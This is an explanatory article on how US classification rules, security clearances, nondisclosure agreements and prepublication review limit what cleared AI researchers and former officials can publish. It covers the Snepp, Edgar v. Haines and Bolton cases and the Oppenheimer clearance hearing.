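# Security clearances, prepublication review and leak prosecutions: how secrecy law limits what AI researchers and the press can say

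## How the US government classifies information and binds the people who see it

The United States government protects military, intelligence and diplomatic secrets through presidential orders, personal contracts and criminal statutes. Information is classified when officials mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure could damage national security. Anyone who wants to see it needs a security clearance, an official finding that the person may receive such information, and must sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement. People who break the agreement can lose their clearance and any money they earned from the disclosure, and can sometimes be imprisoned. Reporters and the general public sign no such agreement, and the government has much less power over what they publish.

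For a long time these rules had little to do with most AI researchers, who worked at companies and universities on material that the government neither owned nor controlled. But in May 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Employees who see classified information on those networks need clearances and must keep the information secret even after they leave their jobs.

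### What officials may classify

The classification rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. An executive order is a president's directive to the executive branch, so a later president can rewrite it without Congress. None has replaced this one, and there is no sign of an amendment. Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that oversees classification. In ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), he still named Order 13526 as the source of the rules.

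The classification level depends on the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order doesn't define when serious damage becomes exceptionally grave, so the choice between Secret and Top Secret depends largely on that official's judgement. Officials must use the lower level if there is significant doubt about which one applies, and must not classify the information at all if there is significant doubt about whether it needs classifying.

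Few people have original classification authority, the power to decide that information should be classified in the first place. They are the president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials whom the president designates, and officials who hold the power by written delegation. Many more people apply markings derivatively, because anyone who summarizes or extracts from a classified document must carry its markings forward. An engineer who quotes the secret part of a test report in a memo must therefore mark the memo secret and has no authority to decide otherwise.

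The subject must also fall into one of eight categories. Some are obvious, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods and cryptology. Others are broad enough to cover a lot of AI work: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.

The condition that matters most for AI companies is that officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. "Control" here means only the power of the agency where the information originated to regulate access to it. If a company trains a model with its own money on its own servers, the model's design does not meet this condition, however much harm its release might do. A study that the same company writes for the Pentagon under contract can meet it. So can a government evaluator's findings about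 the company's model, because the government produced the findings even though it has no claim on the model.

Contractors, licensees and grantees are borderline cases under the control test. If they produce something they believe needs classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The main exception to the test is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information on nuclear weapons and materials secret, as "Restricted Data", from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

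Even when all these conditions hold, the order bars officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security." This rule probably protects a theorem about how neural networks learn. Research into how well a model finds flaws in software has an obvious security use, though, and an official could argue that it is neither basic nor unrelated to national security.

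The government enforces these limits almost entirely internally. People with authorized access who think a classification is wrong may challenge it within the agency, and the order protects them from retribution for doing so. They can then appeal to a panel of senior officials, which also hears appeals from members of the public who have asked an agency to declassify something. Thomas reported that over 1,200 appeals were waiting there, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. The order's challenge procedure excludes manuscripts in prepublication review, in which officials and contractors submit their writing to an agency for approval. Leaked information stays classified even after a newspaper prints it, so a person with a clearance may be unable to confirm or discuss what the public can read.

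Some of the sharpest complaints about excessive secrecy come from the Pentagon. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo of October 5, 2026 that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and trap vital data. According to an Air Force notice from that August, which ExecutiveGov also describes, hundreds of officials have original classification authority, and old programs cause high error rates and frequent overclassification. Feinberg and the Air Force were both arguing for new AI-assisted software, so they had a reason to emphasize the existing system's faults. Still, the complaints come from people who work with the secrets and have no interest in publishing them.

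Classification is supposed to be temporary, so the official who classifies something sets a date for it to end, normally within 10 years and at most 25. There are exceptions for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials can extend shorter periods to a total of 25 years, and agencies can seek exemptions after that.

### Getting a clearance

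A person can apply for a clearance only if a government agency, or a company that does classified work for one, sponsors them for a particular job. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, sets out the stages. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does about 95 percent of these investigations. An adjudicator, usually at the sponsoring agency, then weighs the results and decides whether the person is eligible.

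Investigators used to repeat background investigations every few years. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records now run continuously, and DCSA retired the periodic reinvestigation, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report also says that investigations that spring took an average of 57 days for the tier that includes Secret clearances and 82 days for the tier that includes Top Secret, not counting the time before and after the investigation.

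A contractor's employees go through the same vetting, but the company must first get its own clearance. DCSA examines who owns the company, whether foreigners could influence it and how it would store classified information, and continues to inspect it after granting the clearance. GAO (2026) found that the agency conducted over 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 security violations at such companies in fiscal year 2025. An AI laboratory that takes on classified work therefore accepts government inspection of the relevant part of its business as well as vetting of its staff.

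It is hard to say how many people hold security clearances. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the process, counted 4.2 million eligible people across the government for fiscal year 2019. About 2.9 million of them were "in access", meaning they were using the clearance in their current job, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). A more recent official series covers only the Department of War, where ClearanceJobs put the total at roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal year 2026, with 2.2 to 2.4 million in access.

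The two counts do not establish a trend, and the evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than "several million." The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) explains that the department's series leaves out four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, and includes people who have left but remain eligible. The underlying records are also poor. GAO checked 305 statistics about clearances at seven agencies and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete.

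Under the order, a person must meet three conditions to see classified information: a favorable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know", meaning that the person requires the specific information for authorized government work. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle its holder to browse Top Secret material, and two cleared researchers at the same company may be unable to compare notes if they work on different projects. The need-to-know rule limits what a single spy or careless employee can give away, but it also means that an employee who is worried about something may see only part of it.

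### The agreement that everyone signs

The standard contract is the SF-312, the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. Civil servants and contractors' employees sign the same form. Its July 2013 edition has twelve clauses on two pages.

In clause 1, the signer accepts the agreement's obligations in return for access to classified information. These obligations cover classified information, marked or unmarked, including spoken information. They also cover material that meets the standard for classification and is awaiting a decision on whether to classify it. In clause 2, the signer acknowledges having received a security briefing.

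In Clause 3, the central one, the signer promises never to reveal classified information to anyone without either verifying that the government has authorized the recipient to receive it or getting written permission from the responsible agency. A signer who is unsure whether information is classified must confirm with an authorized official that it is not before disclosing it. Because this duty applies only when the signer is unsure, an engineer who is certain that an essay contains no classified information may publish it under this clause without asking anyone, but takes the risk of being wrong.

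The next clauses deal with breach. Clause 4 states that a signer may lose the clearance, the position that requires it, or their employment, and lists criminal statutes that a disclosure might violate. Clause 5 assigns to the government any royalties or other earnings from disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement. As worded, it does not cover income from a book that contains no classified information. Clause 6 states that the government may ask a court to forbid a disclosure before it happens.

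Under clause 7, classified information remains the property of the government or under its control, and the signer must return any classified material on demand or when the job ends. Under clause 8, the obligations apply while the signer has access "and at all times thereafter", even after resignation or loss of the clearance, unless an authorized official releases the signer in writing. Declassification can end the duty for a given fact, since the promise covers only classified information. Under clause 9, the rest of the agreement stays in force if a court strikes down one part.

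The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 requires agencies to include the statement in clause 10 that the nondisclosure agreement does not override existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), or to use other whistleblower protections. Clause 11 lists the statutes concerned, and in clause 12 the signer confirms having read the agreement and had the chance to read the laws behind it. These clauses do not create a right to give classified evidence of wrongdoing to a newspaper. The main whistleblower statute for civil servants protects public disclosures only where no law or executive order requires secrecy. Whistleblowers can lawfully disclose classified information only to officials who are allowed to receive it.

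People who work with intelligence often sign a second contract, Form 4414, which covers sensitive compartmented information. This is classified intelligence that could expose sources, methods or ways of analysis, and agencies keep it in separate compartments with their own access lists. Unlike clause 3 of the SF-312, Form 4414 expressly requires signers to submit writing for review. The duty lasts for life and covers anything meant for the public, including fiction, that contains or purports to contain compartmented information, describes activities that relate to it, or may derive from it. Signers must submit the text before showing it to anyone without access, including a friend, editor or agent. The agency promises to respond within 30 working days.

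The SF-312 lets an author who is confident that a text contains nothing classified make that judgment alone, while Form 4414 gives the decision to the agency whenever the subject relates to compartmented intelligence, even if the author is sure. Many agencies also impose review duties through regulations or employment contracts, and courts have generally upheld them, so someone who has signed only the SF-312 may still have to submit a manuscript.

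### Agreement, prior restraint and punishment

These contracts are powerful because signers agree in advance to limits on their speech, but they bind only the people who sign. To stop anyone else, the government needs a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech before publication, and American courts are deeply suspicious of such orders. The government's remaining option is to punish someone after publication, usually under the Espionage Act. This 1917 law, now in sections 793 to 798 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime to gather, keep or pass on national defense information without authority.

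The methods can overlap. Clause 6 of the SF-312 lets the government seek a court order against a signer, which is a prior restraint based on a contract. But the outcome mostly depends on who is speaking. For example, a classified finding might show that a new AI model can break into a power grid's control systems. The government evaluator who made the finding promised not to reveal it, and can lose their career for describing it at a conference. A reporter who obtains it made no such promise, so officials who want to stop publication must persuade a judge before the story runs. After it runs, prosecutors can charge the evaluator. American courts have never squarely settled whether prosecutors could also convict the reporter.

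## Prepublication review: Frank Snepp's book and Edgar v. Haines

A judge could order the evaluator in that example to stay silent because the evaluator once signed a promise. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the CIA pioneered this use of employment contracts. The leading early case involved a former CIA officer, Victor Marchetti. According to the opinion in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), he signed a secrecy agreement when he joined the agency and worked there from 1955 to 1969, at one point as executive assistant to the deputy director. After he left, he published a novel and several articles and was planning a book about his time in intelligence. The government believed that he had already disclosed classified information and was about to disclose more, so it sued to stop him.

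In May 1972 the trial judge issued an injunction requiring Marchetti to submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three nearby states, upheld the order but limited it to classified information that Marchetti had acquired at the CIA and that the government had not made public. He kept his First Amendment right to publish everything else. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Marchetti lost largely because, unlike the newspapers, he had signed an agreement.

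When Marchetti submitted his book, *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, for review, the government ordered 339 deletions. It cut the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Officials dropped just over half of the deletions, which suggests that they had initially called too much classified. The dispute over the rest returned to the Fourth Circuit. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), Chief Judge Haynsworth held that Marchetti had effectively given up his First Amendment rights to the information covered by the agreement when he signed it.

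### Frank Snepp and the book without secrets

Marchetti's case was about secrets. It didn't settle what happens to a former officer who skips the review but gives no secrets away.

Frank Snepp worked for the CIA from 1968 to 1976, then published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), he had signed agreements when he joined and when he left, and the first barred him from publishing "any information or material relating to the Agency" without its specific prior approval. That promise was much broader than one to keep secrets. Snepp led the CIA's director, Admiral Stansfield Turner, to believe that he would submit the manuscript before publication, so the agency did not try to block the book, but he never submitted any of it.

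The government sued Snepp for breach of contract. It asked for a declaration that he had broken his agreement, an order making him submit future writing, and a constructive trust on his profits. A constructive trust treats money in one person's hands as held for someone else, who can then collect it. Snepp had already received about $60,000 in advances and stood to earn royalties.

Snepp's lawyers asked the government in a formal written question whether it contended that the book contained classified information, or anything about the CIA that the agency had not made public. The government answered that, for the purposes of this case, it did not. Because of this concession, the trial judge blocked the defense from exploring whether the book contained anything that officials considered classified, and the CIA avoided discussing its secrets in open court.

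The trial judge found that Snepp had deliberately broken his agreement and misled the agency, and gave the government everything it asked for. The Fourth Circuit kept the order on future writing but removed the constructive trust. The appeals judges reasoned that because Snepp had a right to publish unclassified information, the government should get only token damages, plus punitive damages if it could persuade a jury that his conduct was wrongful enough to justify them.

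On February 19, 1980, the Supreme Court restored the trust by six votes to three in an unsigned opinion, without full briefing or oral argument.

The majority started from the trust that comes with a job in intelligence. Snepp had held sensitive posts with frequent access to secrets, and in return had promised to let the CIA review his writing before publication. The book's contents had no bearing on whether he broke that promise. The majority also argued that a former officer is badly placed to judge what is harmless. The CIA, with its wider view of sources and operations, would recognize that a detail that may look trivial to the author could expose an informant.

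In his testimony about the damage, Turner had said that over the previous six to nine months a number of sources had stopped working with the CIA, more had become nervous, and foreign intelligence services had complained that their information might not stay secret. On this view, prepublication review is meant both to catch dangerous passages and to reassure people who risk their lives by talking to the agency.

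The majority thought token damages would deter nobody, and that a jury trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal the information it was trying to protect. It favored a constructive trust, which it called "swift and sure" and which took only what the author had gained from the breach.

### The footnote

Snepp argued to the Supreme Court mainly that his agreement was unenforceable because it was a prior restraint. The majority rejected this in a footnote, noting that he had signed voluntarily and that the agreement was a proper way for the CIA's director to carry out a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. The majority added that even without an agreement, the CIA could have imposed "reasonable restrictions" on activities that the First Amendment might protect in other settings. It found that the government had a compelling interest in keeping important information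 secret and in "the appearance of confidentiality", and that the agreement was a reasonable means of protecting both.

Because of the footnote, a ruling about a contract also addressed a constitutional question. If the power to review depended only on the contract, an employee could dispute what the contract required. The footnote gives agencies a basis for imposing review by regulation too. An agency that wants to read its former employees' manuscripts needs only to be reasonable, which is a far easier test than the heavy presumption officials must overcome to stop a newspaper from publishing. Lower courts have used the footnote as the constitutional standard ever since, although the justices wrote it without hearing argument on the subject.

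Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. He argued that no statute, contract term or rule of common law authorized the trust. Stevens pointed out that the CIA could block only classified material, so it would have had to clear the manuscript unchanged if Snepp had submitted it. Snepp's profits therefore came from writing a lawful book, and he had earned nothing by skipping the review. Stevens compared the agreement to a clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor. Courts enforce such clauses only as far as they are reasonable, and usually not if they last forever.

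Stevens was also unimpressed by Turner's evidence. Turner had spoken of harm from Snepp's book "and others like it", and the others may well have contained secrets. The trial judge had not let the defense ask whether any particular source had quit because of *Decent Interval*. Stevens also noted that the government had told the Court that punitive damages would be enough to protect the CIA's interests. He worried most about the effect on critics, because an agency with the power to review a hostile book can delay it or press the author into changes that secrecy doesn't require.

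The majority replied that Snepp had agreed only to a clearance procedure that judges could review. If he had submitted the book and refused to make the changes the CIA wanted, the agency would have had to go to court and justify an injunction.

Stevens's point about the money is hard to answer. The majority had a stronger case on the risk, because an author who guesses wrong can't take the information back, and punishing only wrong guesses would come too late to help an exposed informant. But neither argument settles how long a review may take or how much the reviewers may cut, which became later authors' main complaints.

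### What a judge will check

Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, did submit his writing, then sued over what the agency removed. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the CIA's review system in *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), which is still the leading ruling on what a court should examine in such a case. The court held that restrictions must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must limit speech no more than that interest requires.

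An author can therefore ask a judge to decide whether the deleted passages are properly classified. The judge looks at the question afresh but gives weight to the CIA's reasons if the agency explains them in detail. The D.C. Circuit expected that judges would normally read the agency's sworn statements in private and inquire further only if necessary. The test is about classification, so an author doesn't win by showing that the public badly needs the information.

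An author's lawyer may not get to see the disputed passages or the government's reasons for cutting them. In 2002 a federal judge ruled that a lawyer for Danny Stillman, a retired government contractor, could read Stillman's manuscript about Chinese nuclear weapons facilities after passing a background check (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Courts can review CIA classification decisions, allow review by attorneys*, 2002). The D.C. Circuit overturned the ruling the next year. It held that the judge should first have tried to settle the classification from the government's papers alone, because that might have made the question of the lawyer's access unnecessary.

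### How a manuscript moves through review

An author first has to work out whether the duty to submit applies. In *Edgar v. Haines*, Judge Niemeyer (2021) set out the rules at the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| Agency | What authors must submit | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything for the public that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on a subject where the author had access to classified information | 30 days as a general rule, longer for long or complex work |
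| Defense Department | Official information about military matters, national security or "subjects of significant concern" to the department | Authors should submit articles at least 10 working days before publication and books at least 30 |
| NSA | Anything the author is not sure is unclassified and approved for release | 25 days |
| ODNI | Anything that discusses the ODNI, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 calendar days, "as priorities and resources allow" |

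The CIA's rule covers books, speeches and online posts, and the agreement its employees sign extends to fiction. The Defense Department's rule applies to current and former civil servants, contractors and service members. Its definition of official information includes anything that "relates to" information in the department's custody, which could cover most of what a former weapons engineer knows about weapons.

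The agency that receives a manuscript can refer it to any other agency with an interest in the contents. The ODNI might send a history of surveillance to both the CIA and the NSA. Each referral adds reviewers with their own ideas of what is sensitive, and the author has to satisfy all of them.

Reviewers then mark what must be removed. At the CIA, they may remove only classified information. At the Defense Department, they may also remove export-controlled information, other restricted material that isn't classified, and unclassified facts that could reveal something classified if a reader put them together.

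A good review takes a lot of research. Ellen Knight, who ran the process at the White House's National Security Council, described it in a court filing posted by the National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes government records. Her staff flagged passages that looked sensitive, then searched official statements, testimony, reports and presidential tweets to see whether the government had already disclosed the information. If it had, the passage could stay. According to the filing, intelligence agencies have cleared hundreds of books by former officials in this way.

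An author who objects to a deletion can negotiate, then appeal within the same agency, and after that can only sue. Agencies face no penalty for missing any of their target times. An author with a publishing contract is often better off accepting a bad deletion than delaying publication to get it reversed.

### Five former officials go to court

Five people who had been through prepublication review, or had avoided it, sued the four agencies in 2019. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University represented them. The case ended before trial, so no court tested their accounts, but the accounts include specific dates and outcomes.

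Timothy Edgar worked at the ODNI from 2006 to 2013. In October 2016 he submitted *Beyond Snowden*, a book about mass surveillance, for review. The ODNI sent it to the CIA and the NSA, and the review finished in January 2017. Some deletions concerned events after he left government, and others concerned facts that were already widely discussed. Edgar accepted the deletions because he didn't want to delay the book and wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers, whom he would need again.

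Richard Immerman, also a former ODNI employee, did contest his reviewers' cuts. He submitted a short history of the CIA in January 2013 and got it back in July. He said the reviewers had cut information that government agencies themselves had published. He appealed, and eventually published roughly 80 percent of the material the agencies had first removed. As with Marchetti's 339 deletions, most of the original objections were dropped once someone had the time and patience to contest them.

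Melvin Goodman spent 24 years at the CIA and submitted nine books to it for review. Reviews usually took less than two months, but the review of *Whistleblower at the CIA* took 11. Goodman believed that every change the agency wanted was meant to spare it embarrassment. Mark Fallon, formerly of the Defense Department, waited from January to August 2017 for a decision on *Unjustifiable Means*, and said that some of the deletions covered material from unclassified congressional reports. He later turned down offers to write articles because he expected delays and objections.

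The fifth plaintiff, Anuradha Bhagwati, had been a Marine Corps officer with access to Secret information. Her memoir was about misogyny, racism and sexual violence in the military. She never submitted it for review and had no plans to submit anything else, but worried that the Defense Department might punish her.

The plaintiffs argued that the duty to submit covered nearly everything a former intelligence employee might write about the government and applied to too many people, including some who had never seen the most sensitive intelligence. They said the standards for deletion gave officials too much discretion. Reviewers could remove facts that were already public, facts the author had learned after leaving, and facts whose release would do no real harm, and they could ignore the public's interest in knowing. The plaintiffs also objected that reviewers had no binding deadline, and that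 terms such as "relates to" and "might be based upon" were so vague that authors had to guess what to submit.

The government argued first that the case didn't belong in court, because the plaintiffs had no reasonable cause to censor themselves and anyone unhappy with a particular deletion could challenge it. It also argued that the rules were in any case a reasonable way to protect secrets.

The Fourth Circuit ruled for the agencies in June 2021, but it rejected the first of these arguments. Niemeyer accepted that the plaintiffs had plausibly described rules that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. Some of them had already decided not to write about certain subjects. The court held that this was enough injury to bring a case, but that the rules were constitutional.

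Niemeyer took the test from *Snepp*. He read that decision as a version of the test courts use for public employees generally, which weighs the employee's interest in speaking as a citizen against the government's interest in doing its work. Since the Supreme Court had already called the secrecy interest compelling in *Snepp*, he only had to ask whether review was a reasonable and effective way to serve it. He added that the plaintiffs had waived any right to object to review as such by signing their agreements, which left only their complaints about how it worked.

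Niemeyer compared the process to a funnel. Agencies review a wide range of writing because accidental disclosures can turn up anywhere, but they remove only a small amount. He justified the number of people covered in the same way, since someone without a clearance can still pick up a fact in the office that leads to a secret. On vagueness, he expected some close cases but thought an ordinary employee would know what writing about national security meant. Most of the deletion standards were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fact was classified.

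His best argument was that a former officer can confirm facts that are already public. If a reporter writes that the CIA runs a base in some country, readers and foreign intelligence services can't be sure it's true until a former CIA officer repeats it. This is a real drawback of letting insiders discuss leaked material, and it explains why an agency might delete something that anyone can find online. It doesn't explain why reviewers would remove facts from the government's own unclassified reports, as Immerman and Fallon alleged, because the government has already confirmed those facts.

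The ruling is weaker on delay. Niemeyer acknowledged that a slow review can postpone speech until it is only of historical interest, but he noted that the agencies have target times and held that a few late books could not make the whole system unconstitutional. He expressly left open whether Goodman's 11-month wait was too long. The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the rules themselves rather than their use against a particular manuscript, and such challenges rarely succeed. An author with one badly delayed book might do better, but would have to sue while the book still mattered.

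In May 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Such a refusal doesn't endorse the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, and other appeals courts remain free to disagree. But the Fourth Circuit's ruling matters a great deal in practice, because its territory includes the CIA and the Pentagon in Virginia and the NSA in Maryland.

The plaintiffs' complaints suggest several reforms: binding deadlines, a narrower duty to submit, no deletion of facts that the government has already published, and some weight for the public interest. The agencies wrote most of these rules and could change them without waiting for a court. With a hard deadline, an overworked reviewer who runs out of time may cut everything doubtful. Letting the author publish if the agency misses the deadline would reduce that problem, but a real secret could then get out when the agency is busy. Restricting the duty to submit to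 people who have held high-level access would reduce the workload with less risk. It would have spared Bhagwati, but not the other four plaintiffs, who all held Top Secret clearances with access to compartmented intelligence.

### John Bolton publishes without approval

John Bolton was President Donald Trump's national security adviser from April 2018 to September 2019, and had a book deal within two months of leaving. He had signed both the SF-312 and Form 4414, the agreement for compartmented intelligence that expressly requires review. In December 2019 he submitted a manuscript of more than 500 pages to the National Security Council. According to the D.C. federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Bolton* (2020), he spent the next four months making extensive changes requested by Ellen Knight, the official reviewing it, and on April 27, 2020 she told him that she no longer considered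 any of it classified.

Bolton now needed only a letter of approval. According to Knight's filing, it never came because Robert O'Brien, Bolton's successor, had ordered a second review without telling her. O'Brien gave the review to Michael Ellis, a political appointee with no experience of deciding what was classified. Ellis flagged hundreds of passages between May 2 and June 9. Knight said that he had checked the text against classification rules without looking for what the government had already disclosed. She also said that government lawyers pressed her to sign a statement for use against Bolton, and that she refused. Several of the lawyers agreed when she suggested that the lawsuit was happening because "the most powerful man in the world" wanted it.

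Knight was defending her own work, and the lawyers' version might differ. But the court's timeline fits her account. Bolton received an oral all-clear in April, heard nothing for weeks, and was then told in a letter on June 8 that the manuscript still contained secrets. By then he had sent the final text to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, without written approval and without telling the government.

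The government sued Bolton in June 2020, a week before the release date, and asked the court to stop publication and order him to tell his publisher to retrieve and destroy existing copies. It didn't sue the publisher, Simon & Schuster, which had signed no secrecy agreement, but relied on a rule that an injunction also binds people who act together with the defendant. If that had worked, the government could have used its contract with Bolton to restrain a publisher it might not have been able to restrain directly.

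Judge Royce Lamberth denied the injunction on June 20. The government had to show, among other things, that it would probably win the case and that an injunction would prevent irreparable harm. Lamberth found that it would probably win. Citing *Snepp* and *McGehee*, he held that mandatory review is not an unconstitutional prior restraint, and after reading classified statements in private he concluded that Bolton had likely published classified information. He wrote that Bolton could have sued if he thought the delay was unfair. But more than 200,000 copies had already shipped and reporters had the book, so an injunction would not have prevented the harm. The White House fairly described the ruling as a defeat for Bolton on everything except timing. Lamberth didn't decide the other First Amendment issues, and a court may rule differently if the government seeks an injunction before a book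 ships.

That left Bolton's money at risk, as Snepp's had been. In October 2020 Lamberth let the government's lawsuit go ahead, and by then the Justice Department had also opened a criminal investigation. In June 2021, under President Joe Biden, the department dropped both. According to Axios' *DOJ drops criminal probe, civil lawsuit against John Bolton over Trump book* (2021), the terms bar the government from bringing the lawsuit again. By then the book had sold about 679,000 print copies, Publishers Weekly reported, and Bolton's lawyer said the deal didn't limit his proceeds.

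Snepp lost his profits even though the government did not contend that his book contained secrets. Bolton kept his, although a judge thought his book probably did contain them. The law had barely changed between the two cases, but the government pursued its claim against Snepp to the end, while a new administration dropped the claim it had inherited against Bolton. The penalty for a former official who publishes without waiting for approval therefore depends heavily on who is in power when the case comes up. In its filing, Knight also warned that political interference could persuade future authors to bypass review.

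In October 2025, a grand jury indicted Bolton on eight counts of transmitting national defense information and ten of unlawfully retaining it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The charges concerned the notes on which his book was based. While in office, he had written more than 1,000 pages of diary-style entries and sent them to his wife and daughter through personal accounts. Prosecutors said the entries included intelligence briefings and meetings with foreign leaders. Some of the content was Top Secret. After he left office, a hacker whom officials linked to Iran broke into his email. Bolton reported the hack but didn't mention that the account contained national defense information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*.

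Bolton's lawyers called the case retribution for his criticism of Trump. That may not fully explain it, because the investigation began before Trump returned to office and career prosecutors supported the charges. Texas Public Radio's *John Bolton, former Trump national security adviser, pleads guilty in classified documents* (2026) quotes Stacey Young, a former Justice Department lawyer who considers this prosecution legitimate, though she has criticized others of Trump's opponents as vindictive.

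In June 2026 Bolton pleaded guilty to one count of retention and agreed to pay $2.25 million. On December 4 Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced him to six months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for five years and Bolton for probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Trump national security adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months in prison* (2026). His lawyers said that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever been prosecuted in a classified-information case for keeping a private diary.

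Mother Jones' *John Bolton sentenced to six months in prison* (2026) reports that Chuang saw a "profit motive" in Bolton's conduct and puts the advance for the book at $2 million. The agreed fine is slightly larger than the advance, so Bolton will lose at least as much as a constructive trust on the advance would have taken, though for a different offense.

Bolton's conviction doesn't settle whether his book contained classified information. The Cyprus Mail's *Trump adviser-turned-critic John Bolton gets six months in prison* (2026) reports that it did not, as Knight's team had concluded in April 2020. Lamberth disagreed that June, based on statements that Bolton's lawyers could not read, and the government dropped its lawsuit before he had to make a final finding.

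## Taking away access: Oppenheimer, SentinelOne and Anthropic

The government had to go to court to take Bolton's money or his liberty, but it can take away a person's access to secrets without asking a judge. Losing access can end the career of a scientist or engineer whose work depends on classified information, and officials can revoke it right after the person has said something they dislike. The best-known case is the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's.

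### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted that the existing design would work, and most of them warned that such a bomb could become a weapon of genocide. In January 1950, President Harry Truman decided to go ahead.

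By 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant to the AEC. That November William Borden, who until recently had led the staff of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a letter of charges.

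Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's ties to Communists in the 1930s and early 1940s. The most damaging involved a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who told him in early 1943 that there was a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before telling security officers, and then gave them a false story. The last charge was about his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb on moral and other grounds, had kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

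A three-member board heard about 40 witnesses in April and May 1954. This was an administrative hearing, but the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, cross-examined like a prosecutor and confronted Oppenheimer with documents that his lawyers hadn't seen. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified information. Meanwhile, the FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reporting on them to the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss.

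Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told the board that people could read the letter of charges as putting a man on trial for his opinions. The physicist Isidor Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary. Oppenheimer was a consultant, Rabi said, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance, although all three members found Oppenheimer loyal. Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, the majority, wrote that he had shown a serious disregard for security rules and had been less than candid with the board. They also found his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program "disturbing", because the program might have moved faster with his enthusiastic support. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented, pointing out that the AEC had most of the same information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

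The commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Strauss and two colleagues said they were not relying on his views about the hydrogen bomb. They cited his continuing contact with Communist acquaintances and "fundamental defects" in his character, shown by his lies about Chevalier. Thomas Murray wrote separately that Oppenheimer was disloyal. Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the commission, dissented.

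His advice was in the charges and the board's findings, but not in the commission's stated reasons. The commissioners did have a real security concern, because any adjudicator would worry about someone who lied to a counterintelligence officer about an approach from a spy ring. But the AEC had known about the lie when it cleared him in 1947, and the big change since then was that he had been on the losing side of the argument over the hydrogen bomb. It is hard to believe anyone would have reopened the case if he had supported the program.

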